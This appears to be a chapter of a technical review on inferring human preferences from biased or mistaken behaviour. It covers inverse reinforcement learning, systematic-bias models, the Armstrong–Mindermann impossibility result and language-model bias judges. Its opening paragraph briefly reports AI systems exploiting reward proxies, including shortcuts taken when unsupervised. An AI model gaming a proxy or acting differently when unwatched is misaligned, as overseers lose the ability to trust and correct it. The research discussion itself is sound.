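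Çağatan and Zhao cite IRD but do not test it. It might help on the supervisor test, where a penalty for taking the shortcut in supervised episodes is evidence that the designer dislikes the shortcut in general. A robot that considered this possibility and planned for the worst case could avoid the shortcut even when unsupervised.

Larger models sometimes inferred the intended task without training on these tests. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before acting, had a hidden score of 48 on the boat race, although the prompt did not mention laps. A version without this reasoning scored −9, and telling it to complete laps raised its score only to 22. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current models would exploit the same proxies.

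## Demonstrators with systematic biases

Most of the methods described so far treat a person's mistakes as random noise, which averages out as evidence accumulates. But people repeat many of their mistakes, such as misjudging how long a journey takes or giving in to the same temptation every afternoon. A learner that models mistakes as random noise will interpret this repetition as evidence of a preference.

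In the commuter example, one trip along the scenic route B raised the probability of S, the hypothesis that scenery is worth 6 minutes of driving, from 0.50 to 0.86. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the commuter wrongly believes route A takes 20 minutes instead of 10:

| Hypothesis | Chance of B with correct beliefs | Chance of B with the false belief | Overall chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
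| S (scenery matters) | 0.73 | 0.998 | 0.78 |
| N (it does not) | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The posterior for S after one trip is 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.29), or 0.73. More trips widen the gap between the two learners. After ten trips, all along B, a learner that allows for a lasting false belief gives a 90% probability that the commuter holds it. It gives S a probability of only 0.65, because someone with that belief would nearly always take B anyway. A learner that assumes the error occurs independently each morning, with the same 20% chance, puts the odds in favour of S at about 24,000 to 1.

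### Choosing a policy once

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a person who can walk to work by three routes. The learner knows that route B has the highest reward, but the person takes A four days running. Boltzmann rationality still predicts B for the fifth day, because once the reward function is known, earlier choices have no bearing on later ones. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead:

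P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

In the model, the person picks a policy once and keeps to it, so four trips along A make policies that favour A more probable, and the model predicts A for the fifth day. The formula also needs a starting distribution over policies that does not depend on rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan chose one that favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state, which makes past behaviour a better guide to future behaviour.

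This changes how much a learner can infer from repetition. In the simplest version, the commuter chooses between always taking A and always taking B, with the same probabilities as for a single trip. Ten trips along B are then no more informative than one, so the posterior for S stays at 0.86.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate other human players, although it had no human data before each game and had to adapt to the player within three minutes. Robot players trained with it as their partner also cooperated better with a simulated human than those trained with a Boltzmann-rational partner. Giving these robots a memory of their partner's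 past actions made little difference, so the improvement may not have come from adapting to individuals.

The reward function was known in all these tests, and Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to future work. They argue that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, a learner cannot use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour. Their own model covers consistent errors that lose fairly little reward. It assigns low probability to policies that lose a lot, so it would also do badly with someone whose habits greatly reduce their reward.

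### Temptation and false beliefs

If researchers know what causes an error, they can include the cause in their model of the person. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and tendency to give in to temptation together. It represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. With k at 1 and d in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, the person changes their mind and takes the $100. An ordinary discount factor never produces this reversal, because each extra day shrinks a reward by the same proportion.

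Suppose someone sets out for a vegetarian cafe 5 steps away and passes a doughnut shop after 3 steps. A doughnut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 one step later. The cafe meal is worth 6, one step after arrival. With k at 1, the discounted values are:

| Where the person is | Doughnut | Cafe meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| At the doughnut shop | 6 − 4/2 = 4.00 | 6/4 = 1.50 |

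A naive agent doesn't foresee the change, so it sets out for the cafe and ends up eating a doughnut. A sophisticated agent foresees the change. If a route that avoids the shop takes one extra step, the cafe is still worth 6/8, or 0.75, and the agent takes that route.

The learner evaluates many combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise, discounting strength and type of agent (naive, sophisticated or free of the bias). It calculates how probable the observed path is under each combination and applies Bayes' rule. If someone heads for the cafe and stops for a doughnut, the learner infers that the person is either very erratic or naive. A naive agent must value the cafe more than the doughnut, since it set out for the cafe, but not by enough to resist stopping. Someone who takes a detour to the cafe may have been avoiding the doughnut shop, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the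 noodle shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the agent knew the area, and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. People rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the new path.
- Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. The model and the participants agreed on the three likeliest explanations of each path, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.
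- A further 50 people saw an agent choose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once, by the long route. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants agreed. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

The last result shows that people do not simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. It is weak evidence that they favour the cafe explanation, because an even split falls within the reported margin of error of 7 percentage points. These experiments use human judgement as the standard, so they would not detect a mistake that people and the model both make. Evans and colleagues say finding a better standard is a priority.

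### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

A person can also be wrong about how the world responds to their actions, like a driver who brakes too late on ice. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that such a person acts almost optimally for the world as they imagine it. Their method has two stages:

1. The learner watches the person perform tasks with known rewards, and looks for beliefs about the effects of actions that would make the person's choices close to optimal.
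2. It then uses those beliefs in place of the true transition probabilities when it infers what the person wants in a new task.

The first stage needs several tasks, because with only one, the learner could explain any behaviour by assuming that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal.

The commuter example shows why a task with a known reward helps. When the commuter is late for a meeting, only speed should matter. If the commuter takes A that morning, the probability of the false belief drops from 20% to about 1%, and a later trip along B raises the posterior for S to 0.85, almost as high as if the false belief had never been a possibility. If the late commuter takes B, the probability of the false belief rises to 67%.

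Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers could treat the reward as known and infer each server's beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. Economists more often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities (rational expectations) and infer the reward. Behaviour cannot determine both beliefs and the reward without further restrictions.

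Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference with a simulated user on a 7 × 7 grid who mixed up the controls, for example pressing "left" and moving down. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the reward under the assumption that the user understood the controls, but succeeded when it used the user's beliefs about the controls, inferred in a first stage from tasks with known rewards. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, without such tasks, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, because an odd belief and an odd reward can explain the same action.

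In one study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant used this inferred belief to work out where each player expected the craft to go next, then chose the action that would take it there. With the assistant, players made significantly more successful landings and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

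Reddy and colleagues take this as support for the inferred beliefs, which they could not check directly. But the assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped even a player who understood the game perfectly. The researchers inferred where players wanted to go next, not their reward functions, so the evidence that the method improves reward inference comes from simulation.

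### Why biased behaviour can reveal more

A biased demonstrator is not necessarily a worse source of evidence. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a range of biases by changing parts of the ordinary Bellman equation, which describes a perfectly rational agent:

| Part of the equation | Bias | Effect on the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Boltzmann noise | Sometimes picks a worse action |
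| Probabilities of outcomes | Illusion of control | Misjudges how predictable outcomes are |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Size of rewards | Prospect bias | Is less sensitive to large amounts, and weighs gains and losses differently |
| Adding present and future reward | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment more than the total |
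| Discounting | Myopia (two versions) or hyperbolic discounting | Gives later rewards too little weight, or none |

They ran exact Bayesian inference in 20 small random environments with 64 candidate reward functions, and gave the learner the correct human model, including the strength of the bias. They measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigned to the true reward function. After 30 observed actions, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner had a lower loss than with a perfectly rational demonstrator. Optimism gave the lowest loss. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

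The advantage arises when a bias makes behaviour depend more on the reward. In one grid world, a rational agent always walks round a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whatever the smaller one is worth. An agent that looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller, nearer reward unless it is worth nothing, so its choice shows whether the smaller reward has any value, while the rational agent's choice does not. Boltzmann noise can help because, as Skalse and Abate's results suggest, how often an agent makes a mistake shows how bad that mistake is.

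Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so the learner gained only 0.004 of the 1.386 units of information it needed to identify the reward function. It gained 0.696 units from a driver who planned three steps ahead. This driver also merged in most cases, but when speed mattered enough, it left the road to overtake the car in front, which was informative but would be dangerous to copy.

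Decisions made without knowing the outcome can be informative too, even if the person makes no mistakes. Suppose another commuter can take a main road, which takes 10 minutes when clear and 30 when jammed, or a scenic road, which always takes 24. If the commuter knows whether the main road is jammed, they will take it when it is clear and the scenic road when it is not, whether the scenery is worth 6 minutes to them or nothing. But if they have only a traffic forecast, the choice depends on how much they value the scenery. Someone who values it at 6 minutes switches to the scenic road when the chance of a jam passes 40%, and someone indifferent to it switches at 70%.

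Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, argue that a learner must observe decisions arbitrarily close to such a switching point to determine a person's preferences exactly. These are probably also the hardest decisions for the person. Other researchers have recommended asking people questions they can answer confidently, but Laidlaw and Russell see a trade-off between making a decision easy for the person and making their preferences easy to identify.

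### The cost of assuming random noise

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of bias depended on the learner having a correct model of the human. When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality for people who had other biases, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In the grid world, for example, a short-sighted agent may take a small reward because it cannot see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearer reward is worth almost as much as the larger one. The choice of human model affected the results much more than which bias the person had.

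The commuter example shows how a learner can end up less accurate than its prior. Suppose the commuter doesn't care about scenery, falsely believes that A takes 20 minutes, and chooses B ten times. The log loss is 0.69 for a learner that keeps its even prior odds, 1.05 for one that allows a 20% chance of a lasting false belief, and 18 for one that assumes correct beliefs and random noise. Allowing for the false belief prevents the learner from becoming almost certain of the wrong answer, though it doesn't lead the learner to the right one.

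An approximate model of the bias may still help the learner. In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of a learner that mistook one version of myopia for the other, for example when it assumed a low discount factor for a person who ignores everything beyond a few steps. But to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, the learner needs a precise model of the bias. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility of training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that the learner at least knows which bias to expect. They did not test this idea, or any of their other results, with real people.

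### People who are still learning

The methods above assume that a person's bias stays the same, but people often improve with practice or discover what they like. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before finding they prefer thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer from a person's choices while they are still learning, without seeing how much the person enjoys each one.

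The paper first considers a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify good actions by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one state, the observer's total loss from acting on this assumption exceeds the learner's by at most 1.

However, the observer cannot recover the rest of the reward function. A commuter who takes B every day may strongly prefer it or find all the routes equally good, and the same ambiguity arises with any demonstrator who always acts optimally. The observer's estimate of the rewards must therefore stay wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, even after unlimited observation.

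More is possible if the person follows the Boltzmann rule using estimates of the rewards that converge to the true values. The observer records how often the person chooses each option and then inverts the rule:

difference in reward = (1/β) × log(ratio of the two frequencies)

If a commuter with β at 0.5 settles into taking B on 73% of mornings and A on 27%, then B is worth 2 units more than A, as in hypothesis S. The commuter's early mistakes distort these frequencies, but they make up a smaller share of the record as trips accumulate. If the commuter's total estimation error grows with the square root of the number of trips, the observer's average error shrinks at nearly the rate of one over that square root. The guarantee is weak for options the person rarely chooses, because a small error in a low frequency can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

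These results assume that β is known and that the person's estimates eventually become correct, which excludes a false belief that experience never corrects. The paper acknowledges that the Boltzmann rule does not capture the limits of human reasoning, because following it exactly would require people to estimate values perfectly. It remains a conjecture that an observer can also efficiently learn to match the person's choice probabilities.

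### Limiting the size of the mistakes

Another approach doesn't specify a bias and assumes only a limit on how much less reward a person's behaviour earns than the best possible behaviour would. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh et al., 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators who share a reward function, and the learner has such a limit for each one. It keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

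Suppose one commuter takes scenic route B, which is 4 minutes slower than route A, and this choice is worse than the best one by the equivalent of at most 1 minute. Then the scenery must be worth at least 3 minutes. If a second commuter with the same limit turns down a scenic road that takes 10 minutes longer, the scenery is worth at most 11 minutes. These bounds hold even if neither commuter chooses perfectly, and each additional demonstrator either narrows the range or leaves it unchanged.

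Kim and colleagues prove that the learner can come close to the reward functions that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. The demonstrators must be varied enough to rule out, between them, every reward function under which the best policy would do badly. The reward functions that remain can include one that gives every action the same reward, so the method picks whichever most favours the demonstrators over a policy assumed to be much worse.

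They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward:

| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
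| Each knows one more portal | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy did badly because it assigns higher rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them ignored most of the portals. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators could use only one of five calculation tools correctly. With all five demonstrators, the model preferred a correct answer to one with at most one mistake 75% of the time. The maximum entropy version averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from a model that scores every answer the same.

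The demonstrators in these tests had different gaps in their knowledge, so each could supply what another lacked. Adding people with the same gap would not help in this way. The method also depends on how the limits are set. If the first commuter is indifferent to scenery and takes B because of a false belief about A, the choice is 4 units worse than taking A, and a limit of 1 excludes the true reward function. A limit of 4 would keep it, but the choice would then show only that the scenery's value is not negative. When the true limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs.

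## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Every method for biased demonstrators described so far starts with some knowledge of the person's mistakes, such as which bias to look for, the true reward in a few tasks, or a limit on how much reward the mistakes lose. Without it, a learner would have to infer both the mistakes and the preferences from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible, even for a learner that can perfectly predict what the person will do in every situation. They also argue that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem, but that argument rests partly on a conjecture.

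### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, the process, including any biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy. Perfect rationality is one planner, and giving in to temptation in a particular way is another. Most methods in earlier sections fix the planner first, then search for R.

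If the planner is unknown, every reward function fits every policy. For any policy π, there is a planner p that ignores its input and always outputs π, so p(R) = π for every reward function R. More data cannot help, because the learner already knows π. Watching a rational agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity about its reward, but new environments need not help when the planner is unknown.

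Suppose the commuter takes route B every morning. The table shows five pairs that fit this behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the top three degenerate pairs. Anyone could construct them from the policy without understanding the commuter.

| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | What the pair implies | Better route under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: takes B whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | The commuter wants nothing | Neither |
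| Greedy: takes the route with the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | The commuter never makes a mistake | B |
| Anti-greedy: takes the route with the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | The commuter is always wrong | A |
| Rational, with correct beliefs | −10 | −8 | The commuter likes the scenery | B |
| Rational, but believes that A takes 20 minutes | −10 | −14 | The commuter is misinformed | A |

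All five pairs predict route B every morning, yet a navigation app that maximised these rewards would recommend different routes.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. To calculate how probable the policy is under a given reward function, the learner has to add up the possibilities for the planner:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), over all planners p

The learner needs a prior over planners, P(p), which it cannot get from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this problem to David Hume's point that we cannot conclude what ought to be from facts about what is unless we add an assumption. They use the term "normative assumptions" for the assumptions a learner needs about what counts as a mistake or as a real preference.

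### How bad the worst case is

A machine that cannot identify the right reward function might still hope to limit the damage from acting on the wrong one. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that it can do so only to a limited extent. In terms of regret, or lost reward, the bound for every policy the machine could follow is:

its largest regret under any R ≥ ½ × the largest regret of any policy under any R

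Every reward function has an opposite, in which the sign of each reward is reversed. Suppose route A has a reward of −1 and route B a reward of 1. Always taking A earns 2 less than always taking B, so its regret is 2, the maximum if rewards must lie between −1 and 1. Under the reversed rewards, B is the bad route. A machine that takes A with probability q has a regret of 2q under the original rewards and 2(1 − q) under the reversed ones. These always add up to 2, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 1. Tossing a coin gives a regret of exactly 1 in both cases.

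This result applies only to a machine that has to guard against every possible reward function. If the machine has reason to consider most of them very improbable, its expected regret can be much lower. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. One reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for the 2018 NIPS conference thought the paper's no-free-lunch theorem added little to Everitt and colleagues' version, and considered the result about simplicity its main contribution.

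### Preferring the simplest explanation

Researchers often get around no-free-lunch theorems by favouring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more probability, typically halving it for each extra bit.

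They show that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any pair that fits. Take the shortest program for a pair that fits the person, and then:

1. Run its planner on its reward function, which produces the policy.
2. For the indifferent pair, write a planner that always returns this policy, and add a reward function that is zero everywhere.
3. For the greedy pair, write a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, and add a planner that picks the action with the highest reward.
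4. For the anti-greedy pair, reverse the signs in the greedy pair.

Each step takes only a few lines of code in an ordinary programming language, so the degenerate pairs are at most c bits longer than the simplest pair, where c is a small number that depends on the language.

A reasonable explanation of behaviour also has a sign-reversed counterpart that fits equally well. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p treats its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. A commuter who loves scenery and plans well behaves exactly like one who hates scenery and always picks the option he likes least. Programs expressing these two explanations have almost the same length, since searching for the smallest number is no more complicated than searching for the largest.

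Armstrong and Mindermann considered several other ways of measuring simplicity, and none of them solves the problem:

- **Limiting the complexity of only one part.** The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy pair has a very simple planner.
- **Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex.** This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.
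- **Penalising slow programs.** The indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner is slower, because it has to run the policy once for each available action to find the one that earns a reward. But if planners can read the reward function's code, a greedy planner can find the policy inside it and run it just once.

### The unproved step

These results prove only that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair, not that a simplicity prior would choose one of them. If the reasonable pair were the simplest and a degenerate pair were 20 bits longer, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would favour the reasonable pair by about a million to one. The NIPS reviewer made a related criticism of a draft, noting that if the constant were large, a huge number of pairs could be at least as simple as the degenerate ones.

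Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also requires the reasonable pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about rationality, to be considerably more complex than the simplest pair. They present this as a conjecture and support it in three ways.

They first point out that a reasonable pair needs a lot of detail, because it has to specify how large each mistake is in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to reproduce these differences as mistakes of particular sizes. The indifferent and greedy pairs don't need this detail, because under them nobody ever makes a mistake.

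Judgements of rationality also vary between people. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair would therefore contain information about the person judging, which is not in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that separates preferences from errors, and have not found one.

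One reader objected online that a person's policy is complex too, so what matters is whether the reasonable pair is more complex than the shortest program that generates the policy. If the brain pursues goals by imperfect methods, that program might have to compute both the goals and the imperfect plans. The degenerate pairs would then contain the reasonable pair and a little extra code. The reader added that the same argument would apply to physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity doesn't help find the laws.

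Armstrong replied that a reasonable pair also generates a detailed record of which actions are mistakes, and that nobody has found a simple way to compute this record from behaviour. This supports the conjecture but does not prove it. The NIPS reviewer at first asked for more rigorous support for this step, but then found the authors' explanation convincing.

Unlike theories in physics, theories of what someone wants can make identical predictions and still recommend opposite actions. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute it without also refuting general relativity, but this does no harm because an engineer can use either theory. By contrast, a commenter gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning. One theory is that the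 person would prefer not to but cannot wake up otherwise, so a helpful machine should reduce the coffee. By similar reasoning, a machine could conclude that people want heroin, because they would enjoy it if they tried it, and that they are mistaken to avoid it.

### Accurate prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion less formally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In the easy version of the problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open. Asking the person does not avoid the difficulty, because the table already includes their answers, and the learner still has to decide which answers to believe.

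Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour. But a perfectly accurate model of the misinformed commuter would predict route B and, if used as a guide, recommend it. To do better than the commuter, a machine needs an error model that identifies which parts of the commuter's behaviour to discard. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning cannot train an error model by rewarding accuracy, because a more accurate model of behaviour also reproduces the mistakes. Studying the brain does not guarantee an answer either. Christiano suspects that the most principled account of what the brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values.

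Narrow tasks are an exception to this argument, because people behave roughly rationally in them and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Christiano's example is driving from one place to another, and the exception may explain why route choice has been such a productive application. Designing a city or running a company is much harder, because the consequences spread well beyond a single task.

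### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner could achieve with weak assumptions about the planner. They accepted that it was impossible with none. In all their experiments they assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This does not rule out the reversed pair, so they added one of two further assumptions:

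- **Some rewards are known.** The learner trains a neural network to imitate how the demonstrator plans in tasks where it knows the reward. It then holds the network fixed and looks for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the other tasks.
- **The demonstrator is close to optimal.** The learner first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

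The experiments used 14 × 14 grid worlds and 12 simulated demonstrators. Some were optimal, and others were short-sighted, prone to temptation, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the 12 also had Boltzmann noise. The table shows the share of the maximum true reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over all the demonstrators.

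| What the learner assumed | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Only that planning is the same across tasks | 2.6% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one, but nearly all the benefit disappeared without an assumption linking the demonstrator's behaviour to good performance. Yet when the researchers moved the walls, the learner that scored 2.6% correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the learner that started from near-optimal planning. This is a small-scale example of Christiano's point that accurate prediction does not reveal what someone wants.

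Another drawback of the neural network was that it could only approximate planning. With an exact planner that assumed optimality, the learner earned 98.1% of the maximum reward when the demonstrator was optimal, compared with 86.9% for the method that used known rewards. The exact planner also did better than both learned planners for every noiseless biased demonstrator, even though its assumption was wrong. With a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, however, the exact planner earned only 8.7%. Shah and colleagues concluded that practical systems would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and using what researchers already know about them.

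Their results fit Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal is a normative assumption, and so is assuming that someone's reward is known in some of the tasks. Their assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is also strong, as they acknowledge, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the experiments do not show whether any of these assumptions is accurate enough for real people.

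### How people read each other

Every day, people work out what others want, often well enough to agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as well as machines, so the two infer that people must share normative assumptions that cannot have been learned from observation alone. For example, if someone pushes a door marked "pull", onlookers assume that the person wanted to go through it and do not consider that the person might have wanted to be stuck outside.

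One way to make such assumptions explicit is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Bob could beat her hand only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action. If we could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, we could tell which reward function she has.

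Besides a brain scan, this approach needs someone to establish which parts of Alice's brain represent the cards, Bob's confidence and her chance of winning. With a computer program, an observer might rely on the variable names, but even those could be misleading. In practice, an observer would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. This works because the observer already assumes a lot about how people's wants relate to their actions.

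Armstrong later developed a research agenda around people's own judgements. It starts with the comparisons people make in their heads, such as wishing they were rich instead of poor. Armstrong proposes eliciting these with short hypothetical questions that don't influence the answers. For example, we might ask the commuter whether they would still take B if A took only 10 minutes. People also have preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be less biased, and these would raise or lower the weight of the others. The theorem does not rule this out, because the method uses thoughts as well as behaviour. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these thoughts as preferences is itself a normative assumption. The agenda only sketches a method, and carrying it out fully would mean working out millions of comparisons that the person has never made.

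### Language models as a source of normative assumptions

Language models learn from text in which people constantly explain, excuse and criticise each other's choices. They might therefore supply the missing assumptions without anyone having to write them down. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a version of this idea. A language model estimates the probability D that a person's choice between two responses reflects a cognitive bias, and the reward model then uses a separate β for each choice:

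β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ determines when a choice starts to lose influence, and k determines how sharply. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02. The reward model therefore learns almost nothing from choices that look biased.

The main experiment used questions designed to trigger 29 biases. For each question, the researchers simulated three biased choices for every unbiased one. A language model trained on these choices with a fixed β gave the unbiased answer to about 2% of new questions. A model trained with the variable β did so for 67.6%, compared with 42.4% before this training. The gain depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 types on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the improvement over a fixed β exceeded 80 percentage points. For the four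 on which its accuracy was close to chance, the improvement was at most one point.

The judge was a small model, and for some biases it systematically picked the wrong answer as the biased one. The researchers corrected this with 20 labelled examples of each bias, so people supplied part of the normative assumption directly. A stronger judge, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the biased answer 98% of the time on a separate set of 205 questions without correction. Language models can evidently learn what psychologists count as textbook errors.

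These questions had answers fixed in advance, but many preferences do not have such answers. It is a logical error to think that someone is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, but no rule of logic determines whether spending four extra minutes on a scenic route is a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, and they defend their method by saying it applies only to biases psychologists have long studied. The method also only discards suspect choices, so if everyone made the same mistake on every question, it would have no unbiased choices left to learn from.

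A judge that reproduced human judgements perfectly would give a learner a usable P(p), a considerable practical advance. But the decision to trust those judgements would still be a normative assumption, so even this judge would not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. It would not settle whose view to follow when people disagree about what counts as a mistake, or whether a view that nearly everyone shares is itself mistaken. A later section considers whether to defer to people's present judgements or to those they would reach after reflection.

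Other experiments suggest that language models can also make poor inferences from behaviour. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Anyone who wanted more money would choose the same way, so these choices are not evidence that people prefer Tenits. Yet when the models chose between a lottery that paid in either currency and a fixed sum in one of them, they favoured the currency that people had chosen. The models also copied loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, from scientific abstracts that described it as a bias.

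Yechiam and Tarabeih measured the models' own choices, so a model that copies a bias might still identify it when asked to judge someone else's decision. Both models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. But the results show that a model can be given a description of a bias and still act on it.

The assumptions may also depend on which language model a developer starts with. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in the values of reward models to the base models they were built on, Llama and Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained new reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Two developers could therefore collect the same human choices and reach different conclusions about what people value.

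## How accurate the model of the human must be

A learner has to assume some model of the human, and nobody expects it to be perfect. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that data from real people differ observably from what the standard models generate. So it matters a great deal whether a nearly right human model leads to a nearly right reward function. If it does, better psychology steadily makes inferred preferences more reliable. Otherwise, even a very good model could leave a machine with a badly wrong reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved results supporting both possibilities and were optimistic overall, while Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic.

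Hong and colleagues measure the error in a human model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts:

divergence = Σ P(a, in reality) × log [P(a, in reality) / P(a, in the model)]

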